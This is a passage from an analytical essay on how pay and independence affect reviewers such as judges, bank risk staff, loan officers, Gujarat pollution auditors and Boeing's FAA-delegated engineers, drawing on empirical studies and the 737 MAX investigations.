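Lawyers who have just lost may mark a judge down in a survey, so a commission needs answers from both sides. That would be difficult in immigration court, where the same government lawyers appear every week and many of the people they oppose have no lawyer. An average score would mostly reflect the government lawyers' opinions unless the commission reported each side separately. Respondents can also be prejudiced. Gill, Lazos and Waters (2011) studied a newspaper's survey of lawyers in Clark County, Nevada, and found that women and minority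 judges received lower scores than comparable white male judges.

Little research has tested whether judges rated in this way make better decisions. The scores mostly measure conduct that people in the courtroom can see, and a judge who is prepared and courteous may still be wrong about the medical evidence. To find such errors, someone has to read the files for a sample of the judge's decisions, including those nobody appealed.

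## Bank risk staff and loan officers

A borrower who should never have had a loan often stops repaying within months, so a bank discovers its mistaken approvals much sooner than a court discovers its mistaken decisions. Loan officers, who approve or refuse applications, are therefore among the few reviewers an employer might be able to rate fairly by results. Staff in the control function estimate how much a business unit could lose, check that it follows the law and warn senior managers when it takes too much risk. They are harder to rate because a unit can make money for years before anyone finds out that they should have objected.

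Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders and executives could earn large bonuses by taking *tail risks*, bets that raise profits in most years but occasionally cause enormous losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, describe a common explanation of the crisis, that risk managers were unable to restrain these traders and executives. Outsiders can't easily tell whether profits come from skill or from tail risk, so a bank needs someone inside who can tell and is willing to object. But a risk manager whose bonus rises with trading profits gains from the same bets, at least until the loss arrives. After the crisis, regulators tried to remove this incentive.

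### A dismissal at HBOS

In late 2004 the British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk. Moore says he lost his job for warning that the bank was "going too fast" in its sales and lending. The chief executive, James Crosby, said Moore's job had become redundant. According to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, the accountancy firm KPMG reported in April 2005 that it had no evidence that the bank had dismissed Moore for doing his job too well.

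HBOS's chairman called KPMG's report independent. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, and domain-b's *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (2009) put its 2008 fees from HBOS at £11.4 million. In The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back Crosby claims*, Moore replied to Crosby that HBOS could not have made his post redundant because regulators required banks to have someone in it. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), denied relying too heavily on KPMG. The FSA's own 2004 assessment had found that HBOS's risk staff needed more influence over the business, according to The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*.

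HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, which makes Moore's warning look right. The near-collapse is weak evidence of why Crosby dismissed him four years earlier, and treating it as proof risks outcome bias.

### Rules on the pay of control staff

The main European rule is Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive. It requires banks to pay control staff for achieving the objectives of their own function, regardless of how well the business they check performs. For example, a compliance officer could earn a bonus for finishing the year's planned inspections, but not because the trading desk had a good year. A committee of the board must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, so that the executives they check do not make the final decision on it. In its guidelines on the directive, the European Banking Authority adds that most of the pay of control staff should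 be fixed.

The European Union also requires banks to give their risk managers enough authority, stature and resources, and access to the board. A 2024 amendment, which member states had to apply from January 2026, formally defined the control functions.

Britain kept the rule on pay after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Control Functions*, in the version in force in May 2025, also requires the pay to be high enough to attract qualified and experienced people. Otherwise a bank could comply by paying its risk staff a low flat salary and lose the best of them to trading jobs. The British rule cites a standard from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators and central banks. The board's 2009 principles on bankers' pay also state that the pay of risk and compliance staff should not depend on the business areas they oversee.

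A bank can follow these rules and still put commercial pressure on its reviewers. For example, a bank that makes "approve new products within ten days" an objective of its compliance department rewards speed while complying with the wording of Article 92. The rules also do not prevent a bank from promoting the risk managers who object least.

Paying senior risk staff in shares also ties their pay to the bank's value. EU regulation treats managers of control functions as people whose decisions can materially affect a bank's risk, and large banks must generally pay such people at least half of any sizeable bonus in shares or similar instruments. A head of risk may therefore earn a bonus based only on the risk department's work but receive at least half of it in a form that gains value when the bank does. Paying AI risk evaluators in cash instead of equity would avoid this problem.

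### Chief risk officers and the worst days of the year

Researchers cannot easily test whether stronger risk departments make banks safer, because banks choose how strong to make them. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored each group every year on six measures. Four covered whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average committee. They combined the six measures into one index using principal component analysis, which chooses the weights that capture as much of the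 measures' shared variation as possible.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk as the average loss on its shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. The average bank lost 4.7% on such a day. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had between 5% and 13% less tail risk the following year, depending on the method of comparison. That would reduce the typical bad-day loss from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher returns in 2007 and 2008.

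This correlation could arise without any help from the risk officer, because a board that dislikes risk will probably both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences in culture. But a bank could still become more cautious and change both things at once. They therefore also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, around the time of the Russian financial crisis, which the bank's own change of attitude should not affect. The link with tail risk remained, but banks of similar size may have more in common than their risk departments. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

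The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on the index as a whole. American companies must publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of cases. For most of the others, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. Higher relative pay was associated with lower tail risk across banks, but the link was not statistically reliable when each bank was compared only with itself over time. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better board committee. The study therefore gives some support to giving risk officers high standing, but it does not test the European pay rule, because the index measures how much risk officers earned and Article 92 concerns what their pay depends on.

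Banks do not seem to have learned much from their bad results. Those with the worst days in 1998 had a lower index over the next decade than other banks of similar size, and they did not raise it any faster. In 1994, 40% of the banks in the study had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all the surviving banks did, so having one was not enough to keep a bank out of trouble.

### Loan officers paid by volume

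*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a large American bank that gave a commercial incentive to only some of the officers who judged its small-business loans in New England. The bank had long paid these officers a fixed salary. In January 2005, for about half of them, it cut the salary by a fifth and added a bonus, hoping they would find new customers. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Officers could not receive the bonus if a later check found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of their approvals.

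The bank chose these officers because their records were in one of two personnel systems left over from a merger, so the choice was not random. But the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. It covers more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

The officers on the bonus approved more of the applications they received, but did not attract noticeably more applications or better ones. The number of loans rose by 31% and their average size by 15%. Officers on the bonus approved 17% of loans for more than the customer had requested, compared with about 3.5% in the comparison group. Decisions took about three days less, from a baseline of roughly 40 days. In the comparison group, 4.3% of borrowers were at least 90 days behind on their payments within a year, and the bonus raised this by 1.2 percentage points.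 The officers had moved their effort towards what the bank was measuring, as the multitask model predicts.

On paper, the approved loans looked as safe as before. The borrowers' credit scores were no lower, and the bank charged them similar interest rates. But officers on the bonus made less use of what Agarwal and Ben-David call *soft information*, such as an officer's doubts after interviewing a business owner. They gave about twice as much weight to outside credit scores and almost none to their own risk ratings. A manager reading the files would have found little wrong, and the 5% limit on unsatisfactory work did not prevent the rise in defaults.

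The bank's risk staff monitored the scheme every month. At the beginning of 2006 they told management that defaults were higher than expected and recommended abolishing it. The bank followed their recommendation and went back to fixed salaries. A higher default rate does not prove that the bank lost money, since the additional loans also earned interest, but management evidently thought the extra interest was not worth the extra defaults. Having actual defaults to point to after only a year helped the risk staff make their case.

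Bonuses for loan volume may distort lending even when officers have no discretion and loans are approved by a score alone. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines loans made in this way by officers who earned such bonuses. When an application scored below the cut-off, officers tried repeatedly to raise its score. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were adjusting applicants' information to reach the cut-off.

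### Rewarding good loans and penalizing bad ones

The New England bonus paid the same whether or not the borrower repaid. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested bonuses that depended on repayment. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real small-business loan applications. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session had six files: four loans in good standing, one in default and one application that the lender had refused. The officers did not know these proportions.

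The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session. The table shows the three main schemes in rupees and the total an officer would earn by approving all six files or only the four good ones. The totals treat the application that the lender refused as a bad loan.

| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused | Approving all six | Approving only the four good ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
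| Weak bonus | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong bonus with penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Under the weak bonus, an officer who judges every file correctly earns 20 rupees more than one who approves everything without reading. Under the strong bonus, the difference is 200 rupees, when the typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour. Under the volume bonus, the officer who judges correctly earns 40 rupees less than the one who approves everything.

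The strong scheme also makes both kinds of error expensive. Refusing a good loan means giving up 50 rupees, and approving a bad one costs 100. If an officer thinks a loan has a probability p of being repaid, approving it is worth

50p − 100(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above two-thirds, so the scheme gives officers no reason to refuse everything. An employer could raise the penalty to encourage caution or lower it to encourage lending.

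Officers approved 71% of applications under the weak bonus. The volume bonus raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points and cut profit per approved loan by up to 5% of a typical loan's size. The strong scheme lowered the overall approval rate by less than 4 points, but it made officers 11 points less likely to approve a loan that had gone into default. Profit rose by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or roughly 3% of a typical loan's size. Rewarding officers for results therefore made them better at telling good loans from bad, whereas simply demanding caution might have made them refuse more of both.

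The officers improved partly by reading more. In half of the sessions, they had to pay 3 rupees to open each additional section of a file. They looked at about four sections on average, and the strong scheme led them to look at roughly one more.

The volume bonus changed officers' risk ratings as well as their lending decisions. Cole and colleagues asked officers to rate each applicant's credit risk, and told them that the ratings would not affect their pay or be reviewed. Officers on the volume bonus still rated the same applicants about 0.16 standard deviations more favorably. The experiment cannot show whether they missed warning signs because they were looking less hard, wanted their ratings to match the approvals they were about to give, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. In any of these cases, a bank that relied on its officers' ratings would think its loans had become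 safer when they had become riskier.

How carefully officers read depended more on the individual than on the pay scheme. The strong scheme led them to open 23% more sections than the weak bonus did, but under the weak bonus, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45% more than one at the 25th. Older officers tended to read less, which Cole and colleagues attribute to having fewer promotions ahead of them. In the New England study, officers with longer service were also more willing than their colleagues to approve loans once the bonus was offered. Fear for their careers can evidently make reviewers more careful when their employer wants accurate decisions.

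### Why results were usable here

More than 90% of defaults on these loans occurred within five months. The researchers already had the repayment records, so they could pay officers at the end of a session. Bad loans were also common. An officer who completed all 15 sessions judged 90 files, 15 of them for loans that had defaulted, far more than the four dangerous releases that the hypothetical reviewer would see in ten years.

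The job was also unusually simple. Other staff found the customers and collected the documents, so officers had no competing sales target. Every mistake had a monetary cost. The bank bears the loss when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to want bad loans refused. None of the officers had a manager waiting for a particular loan to be approved.

### A bonus three months later

Outside an experiment, a bank has to wait to see whether a borrower repays. Cole and colleagues tested the effect of a short delay by paying some bonuses after 90 days instead of immediately. Among officers who had to pay for additional sections of the file, an immediate strong bonus led them to buy about 1.2 more sections than an immediate weak one. When it was paid after 90 days, the same strong bonus led them to buy about 0.5 fewer. Profits per loan also seemed to fall, though that result was less certain.

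An officer may have bills to pay now, or expect to have left the bank before the bonus arrives. The experiment itself could also explain some of the drop, if officers doubted that visiting researchers would still be around to pay them. But three months is very short by the standards of bank regulation. EU rules require large banks to hold back at least 40% of senior risk-takers' sizeable bonuses, generally for four years or more.

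In the experiment, officers approved about as many loans under a deferred volume bonus as under an immediate one, but the loans they approved were more profitable. A regulator who cannot stop banks from paying bonuses for loan volume may therefore still do some good by requiring them to defer the bonuses.

Regulators have also proposed *clawbacks*, which let an employer take back money it has already paid. To imitate one, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session and deducted any losses from it. These officers seemed to read slightly more and lend slightly more cautiously, but their loans were not much more profitable.

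Delay is a bigger problem for a chief risk officer than for a loan officer, because the losses from misjudging tail risk may not appear for a decade. If a bank waited that long to pay the bonus, it would know more about whether the judgement had been right, but the bonus would probably do little to make the officer more careful at the time.

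## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A second person can check a pollution reading by taking it again, whereas banks have to wait to find out whether their reviewers judged well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that used such repeat readings in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Four economists ran it with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to find out whether auditors report more honestly when the factories they audit no longer choose and pay them.

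### An audit for less than the cost of the tests

The Gujarat High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to keep factories within pollution limits. Each year, a plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

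The court also required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

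Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have done all the tests. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely used them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

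### New terms for half of the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system.

Each of the 233 plants had to accept an auditor chosen at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. A plant could therefore no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting high pollution or reward one for reporting low pollution with the next year's contract.

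The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. It was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit regardless of the findings, enough to pay for the tests and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves, so they did not compete with the auditors for the work. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings.

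In the second year, they linked the fee to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely a pollutant's readings vary, puts all the pollutants on one scale. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per liter and a standard deviation of 203 at some of the plants. An auditor who reported 28 where the back-check found 130 would score about −0.5. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

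Averaging the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks makes sense because pollution changes from day to day. An honest auditor's readings will sometimes be above the back-check and sometimes below, so the differences tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out if the auditor understates every reading. But averaging can also hide an understated figure for one pollutant when the figure for another is inflated. And because the scheme ranked auditors against each other, a quarter of them would have received the lowest fee even if all had been honest.

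### How the auditors and the plants responded

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit, so the cluster in the auditors' reports did not come from owners spending just enough on filters to comply. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors were apparently writing down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything.

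| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | about 5% |

The last row shows the gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant and the share that back-checks found compliant. The new rules reduced this gap by about 80%. False clearances became much rarer but did not disappear. Auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

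Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was working under the new rules. The new terms therefore did not produce this difference by attracting more honest auditors, and good character, which Judge Cox had trusted to protect military judges, cannot explain it.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, obscures this difference by giving a single figure of 28% for air and water together. Part of the average effect comes from a few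 extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when they found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had not punished the worst offenders, accurate reports might have reduced pollution very little.

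Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about how much harm the pollution does.

### Which change did the work?

In the first year, every plant under the new rules got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately and get useful estimates.

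They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment alone would not help an auditor whose fee was too low to cover the tests. Auditors whom nobody checked could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Some evidence for this last point comes from hospitals in Buenos Aires, where Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The rest of the argument is economically plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

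Back-checks may do some good by themselves, even where nobody can change who pays the auditors. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked started to report more accurately on plants in that system, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

Accuracy pay is easier to examine because it began a year after the other changes. During the first year, reported pollution under the new rules fell each season, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. It jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, and then started falling again. There was no similar jump under the old system. Duflo and colleagues infer that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful than the first-year changes had.

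They are probably right, but this evidence is weaker than the main comparison because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time. The researchers had also explained the formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors received feedback along with the bonus, and the feedback alone might have made some of them more careful. The researchers had also randomly assigned auditors again for the second year. Finally, the jump was in the pollution that auditors reported, and the researchers could not compare changes in accuracy directly because there were no first-year back-checks under the old system.

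### Rating auditors on whether the reading was true

Paying auditors for accuracy suited this job because a back-check could show within days whether a report was true, which the auditor controls. If the regulator had instead rated auditors by later harm, such as dead fish or illness downstream, the ratings would have depended on the weather, the other factories on the river and how hard anyone looked for harm.

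Back-checks also avoid the selective labels problem, because a college can repeat a reading whether or not the auditor reported it as compliant. False clearances and false alarms both lower an auditor's accuracy, so auditors can't protect themselves by reporting every plant as non-compliant.

Auditors filed about 13,000 readings over the two years, or roughly 20 per report. An auditor with ten plants would therefore submit about 200 readings a year and could expect about 40 back-checks, enough to reveal a habit of understating pollution.

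The method could still penalize an honest auditor. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. The auditor would correctly report clean air, and an unannounced back-check ten days later would find dirty air. Auditors were also supposed to advise plants on controlling pollution, but the bonus rewarded only accurate readings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that paying this way would draw effort away from the advice if the two tasks compete for an auditor's time.

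Someone also has to make sure the back-checkers are honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that the improvement might shrink over a longer period if the back-checkers began colluding with auditors. The back-checkers had little time to start colluding during the two-year experiment.

### From the experiment to national rules

Gujarat changed its system in 2015. J-PAL reports that the regulator's software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not mention back-checks or accuracy pay in its account, and it gives no later data on whether auditors stayed accurate. Random assignment means auditors no longer need to please a plant to keep its business, but if the state left out the back-checks, they could still save money by skipping the tests.

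In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors nationwide. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They require a supervising agency to monitor auditors' performance but not to repeat any readings. An auditor's duties under the rules also include audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can hire the same auditors for that work, an auditor may still have a reason to please them. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* recommends paying auditors from a pool. It also notes that nearly a fifth of posts at the Central Pollution Control Board were vacant in May 2025, which matters because accurate reports achieve little if nobody acts on them.

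When an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the audits merely advisory. However, an official who overrules an auditor must give written reasons and get a senior colleague's approval. Independently repeating the reading would settle many of these disputes better, since officials can also make mistakes or come under pressure. The article also criticizes the rules for not requiring the reports to be published, because residents and researchers need them to look for suspicious clusters of readings just below the limit.

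### Credit ratings and Italian town halls

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives whenever the party they audit hires them. This would apply to an evaluator that an AI company hires to test its own model. They cite two studies of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit what happened in Gujarat.

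In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, but Italy had begun one in 2011, when it stopped letting mayors choose the auditors of their own municipal budgets and started assigning them at random. The change was part of a larger austerity package. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the rest of the package took effect at once, while random assignment reached each town only when its current auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore compare towns that already had a randomly assigned auditor with towns still waiting for one, which isolates the effect of assignment better than the Gujarat experiment could.

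In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that assigning auditors to towns at random broke their connections with mayors. Towns then ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they became better at raising taxes, and the improvement lasted. These results measure the towns' finances, so they do not show directly that the auditors' reports became more truthful. But the gains were largest where mayors had previously had the most opportunity to control their auditors, as one would expect if independence was the cause.

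The gains were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests that there may be a trade-off between impartiality and local knowledge, since an auditor picked by the mayor may be biased but notice things that an outsider would miss. This hardly mattered in Gujarat, because any competent team can sample a chimney's emissions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning each auditor for more than a year when the work takes longer to learn, such as auditing a company's accounts.

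## Company engineers who certify aircraft for the regulator

Few people outside the manufacturer know a new airliner's design well enough to check it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, therefore authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf, an arrangement called *delegation*. The manufacturer still pays these employees, rates their work and decides whether to promote them.

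The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use it too, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the current system, a company sets up a unit of employees who can approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts for the FAA. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009, with more than 1,000 members. The FAA called the unit's engineers "authorized representatives" when it was certifying the 737 MAX and now calls them *unit members*. During a delegated task, a unit member is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. But many unit members also do ordinary engineering work for Boeing, so an engineer might work on a company task in the morning and decide for the government in the afternoon whether one of the company's designs meets the rules.

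### Seventy-nine tasks out of ninety-one

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, played a central part. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and concluded that the FAA had delegated too much.

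The FAA meant to delegate work on low-risk or well-understood designs so that its own staff could concentrate on features that were new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The count does not show how important the additional tasks were, but several investigations concluded that the FAA should have kept some of them.

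The Committee found several cases in which unit members did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Yet some of these engineers had tried to raise the issues inside Boeing, so delegation had put people with enough knowledge to spot problems where they could see them.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members, and 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". A whistleblower later gave the results to the Committee. Engineers can feel pressure and resist it, so the survey does not show that pressure changed any of their findings. It could also miss engineers who had learned to anticipate what their managers wanted and so were never pressured.

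Boeing had good reason to conduct the survey, because in 2015 it had settled a series of enforcement cases with the FAA. The FAA had found that employees who were supposed to represent the regulator were representing Boeing instead. The settlement barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for the company. Boeing presented the survey results a year later under the title "Undue Pressure: Key Learnings and Next Steps", so it evidently recognized a problem. The problem may have persisted, since the FAA opened investigations into potential undue pressure on Boeing's unit members in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

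Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the MAX had complied with FAA regulations. The Committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be badly flawed. Two very similar crashes so soon after certification are hard to attribute to bad luck, so they are good evidence that the review of the MAX failed, even though judging a decision by its result can be unfair. The crashes do not show which reviewers made a mistake or why.

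### A request to stop the production line

The Committee's clearest example of schedule overriding a safety concern comes from the Renton, Washington, factory where Boeing assembled the MAX. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, warned his superiors in June and July 2018 about exhausted employees, missed deadlines and quality problems, and advised them to halt production temporarily. Boeing did not, and Pierson retired that August. The Seattle Times reported that when work groups at the plant asked about a pause to catch up, managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price.

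Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and found that it had already dealt with some of the issues. He also said that Boeing had reported back to Pierson, which Pierson denies. When asked by the Committee's chairman, Muilenburg said Boeing had not slowed production in response to the concerns.

Pierson's case shows how expensive a refusal can look to a manufacturer, although he was not a unit member and the Committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. A unit member who withholds approval late in a program may cause their own employer the same kinds of loss.

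### Managers inside the regulator

Moving certification work from Boeing back to the FAA would not necessarily have freed it from commercial pressure, because FAA managers were sometimes more accommodating to Boeing than their own engineers were. The House Transportation Committee found that senior FAA managers had acted against the safety recommendations of the agency's technical experts to support Boeing's business interests. The disputes included one over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and another over lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

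In a draft survey report from February 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service said there was too much external influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Across the aviation safety organization, nearly half of respondents disagreed that the FAA bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. These are opinions, and some may come from engineers whose managers had good reasons to overrule them, such as treating manufacturers consistently or avoiding a costly change that would do little for safety. Even so, a regulator should worry when so many of its own experts distrust its decisions.

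FAA managers can feel this pressure without owning Boeing shares. A manufacturer that considers a refusal unreasonable can call a senior official, but passengers don't know about a mistaken approval until something goes wrong. A manager who hears mainly from manufacturers, as the chief judge in *Mabe* heard mainly from commanders, may come to see caution as the main error to correct.

### What Congress changed in 2020

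The U.S. Congress responded in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Some of its provisions protect unit members from their employer, and others apply to the FAA's own staff.

| Section of the Act | Main change |
|---|---|
| 105 | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that act on an airliner's controls without a command from the crew. A knowing violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. |
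| 106 | The FAA must check the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical design feature before delegating findings on it, unless the task is routine. |
| 107 | The FAA approves each new unit member and can withdraw its approval. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face fines for interfering with unit members. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members from talking to FAA staff. |
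| 110 | Manufacturers and FAA staff involved in a certification dispute can appeal. The FAA must give a written decision and disclose private contacts between senior officials and the manufacturer during the appeal. |
| 111 | FAA supervisors may not oversee a company that employed them in the past year. A company may not use someone who inspected it for the FAA in the past two years to represent it before the agency. |
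| 113 | FAA engineers and inspectors get a confidential way to report safety concerns without punishment. |
| 114 | FAA employees may not receive awards or other pay for meeting schedules, quotas or deadlines for aircraft certificates. |
| 118 | Manufacturers and their suppliers may not dismiss employees, or penalize them in pay or conditions, for reporting a safety violation. |

Sections 105 and 107 address the failure to pass on information about the MAX. The company must now disclose the facts, and a unit member who worries about a design can speak to the FAA without the company's permission. Section 106 also responds to the crashes, which the Committee attributed partly to faulty assumptions about how pilots would react.

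The Act bans interference with unit members but defines it narrowly, as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or as duties that conflict with a member's work for the FAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes the ban more broadly, as covering undue pressure on unit members and the assignment of unrelated work. A supervisor could be fined for shouting at an engineer who refuses an approval, but probably not for giving the engineer a slightly smaller raise six months later, unless someone could prove the reason and persuade the FAA that it was egregious. Section 118 covers pay, but the engineer would still have to connect the smaller raise to a report of a violation.

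Unit members must report interference to an office inside their own company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA. The FAA therefore first sees many complaints in the company's words. Unit members also have the right to contact FAA staff directly, which offsets this if they are willing to do so.

Section 114 applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to the regulator by banning rewards for speed. The ban does not prove that the FAA had been giving such rewards. It also does not cover rewarding managers for keeping manufacturers satisfied, which could encourage approvals as effectively as a deadline.

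### The expert panel's report on Boeing

The Act also required an independent panel to examine how companies with delegated authority managed safety. Its 24 seats included some for NASA, the FAA, labor unions, airlines and other companies with delegated authority. A recommendation needed the support of at least 18 members. The panel met for a year from March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Its conclusions appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

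By then Boeing had changed who supervised its unit members. In 2019 it made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units whose products they worked on. In 2021 it separated the administration of delegated work from its design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser whom unit members could consult with concerns about their work.

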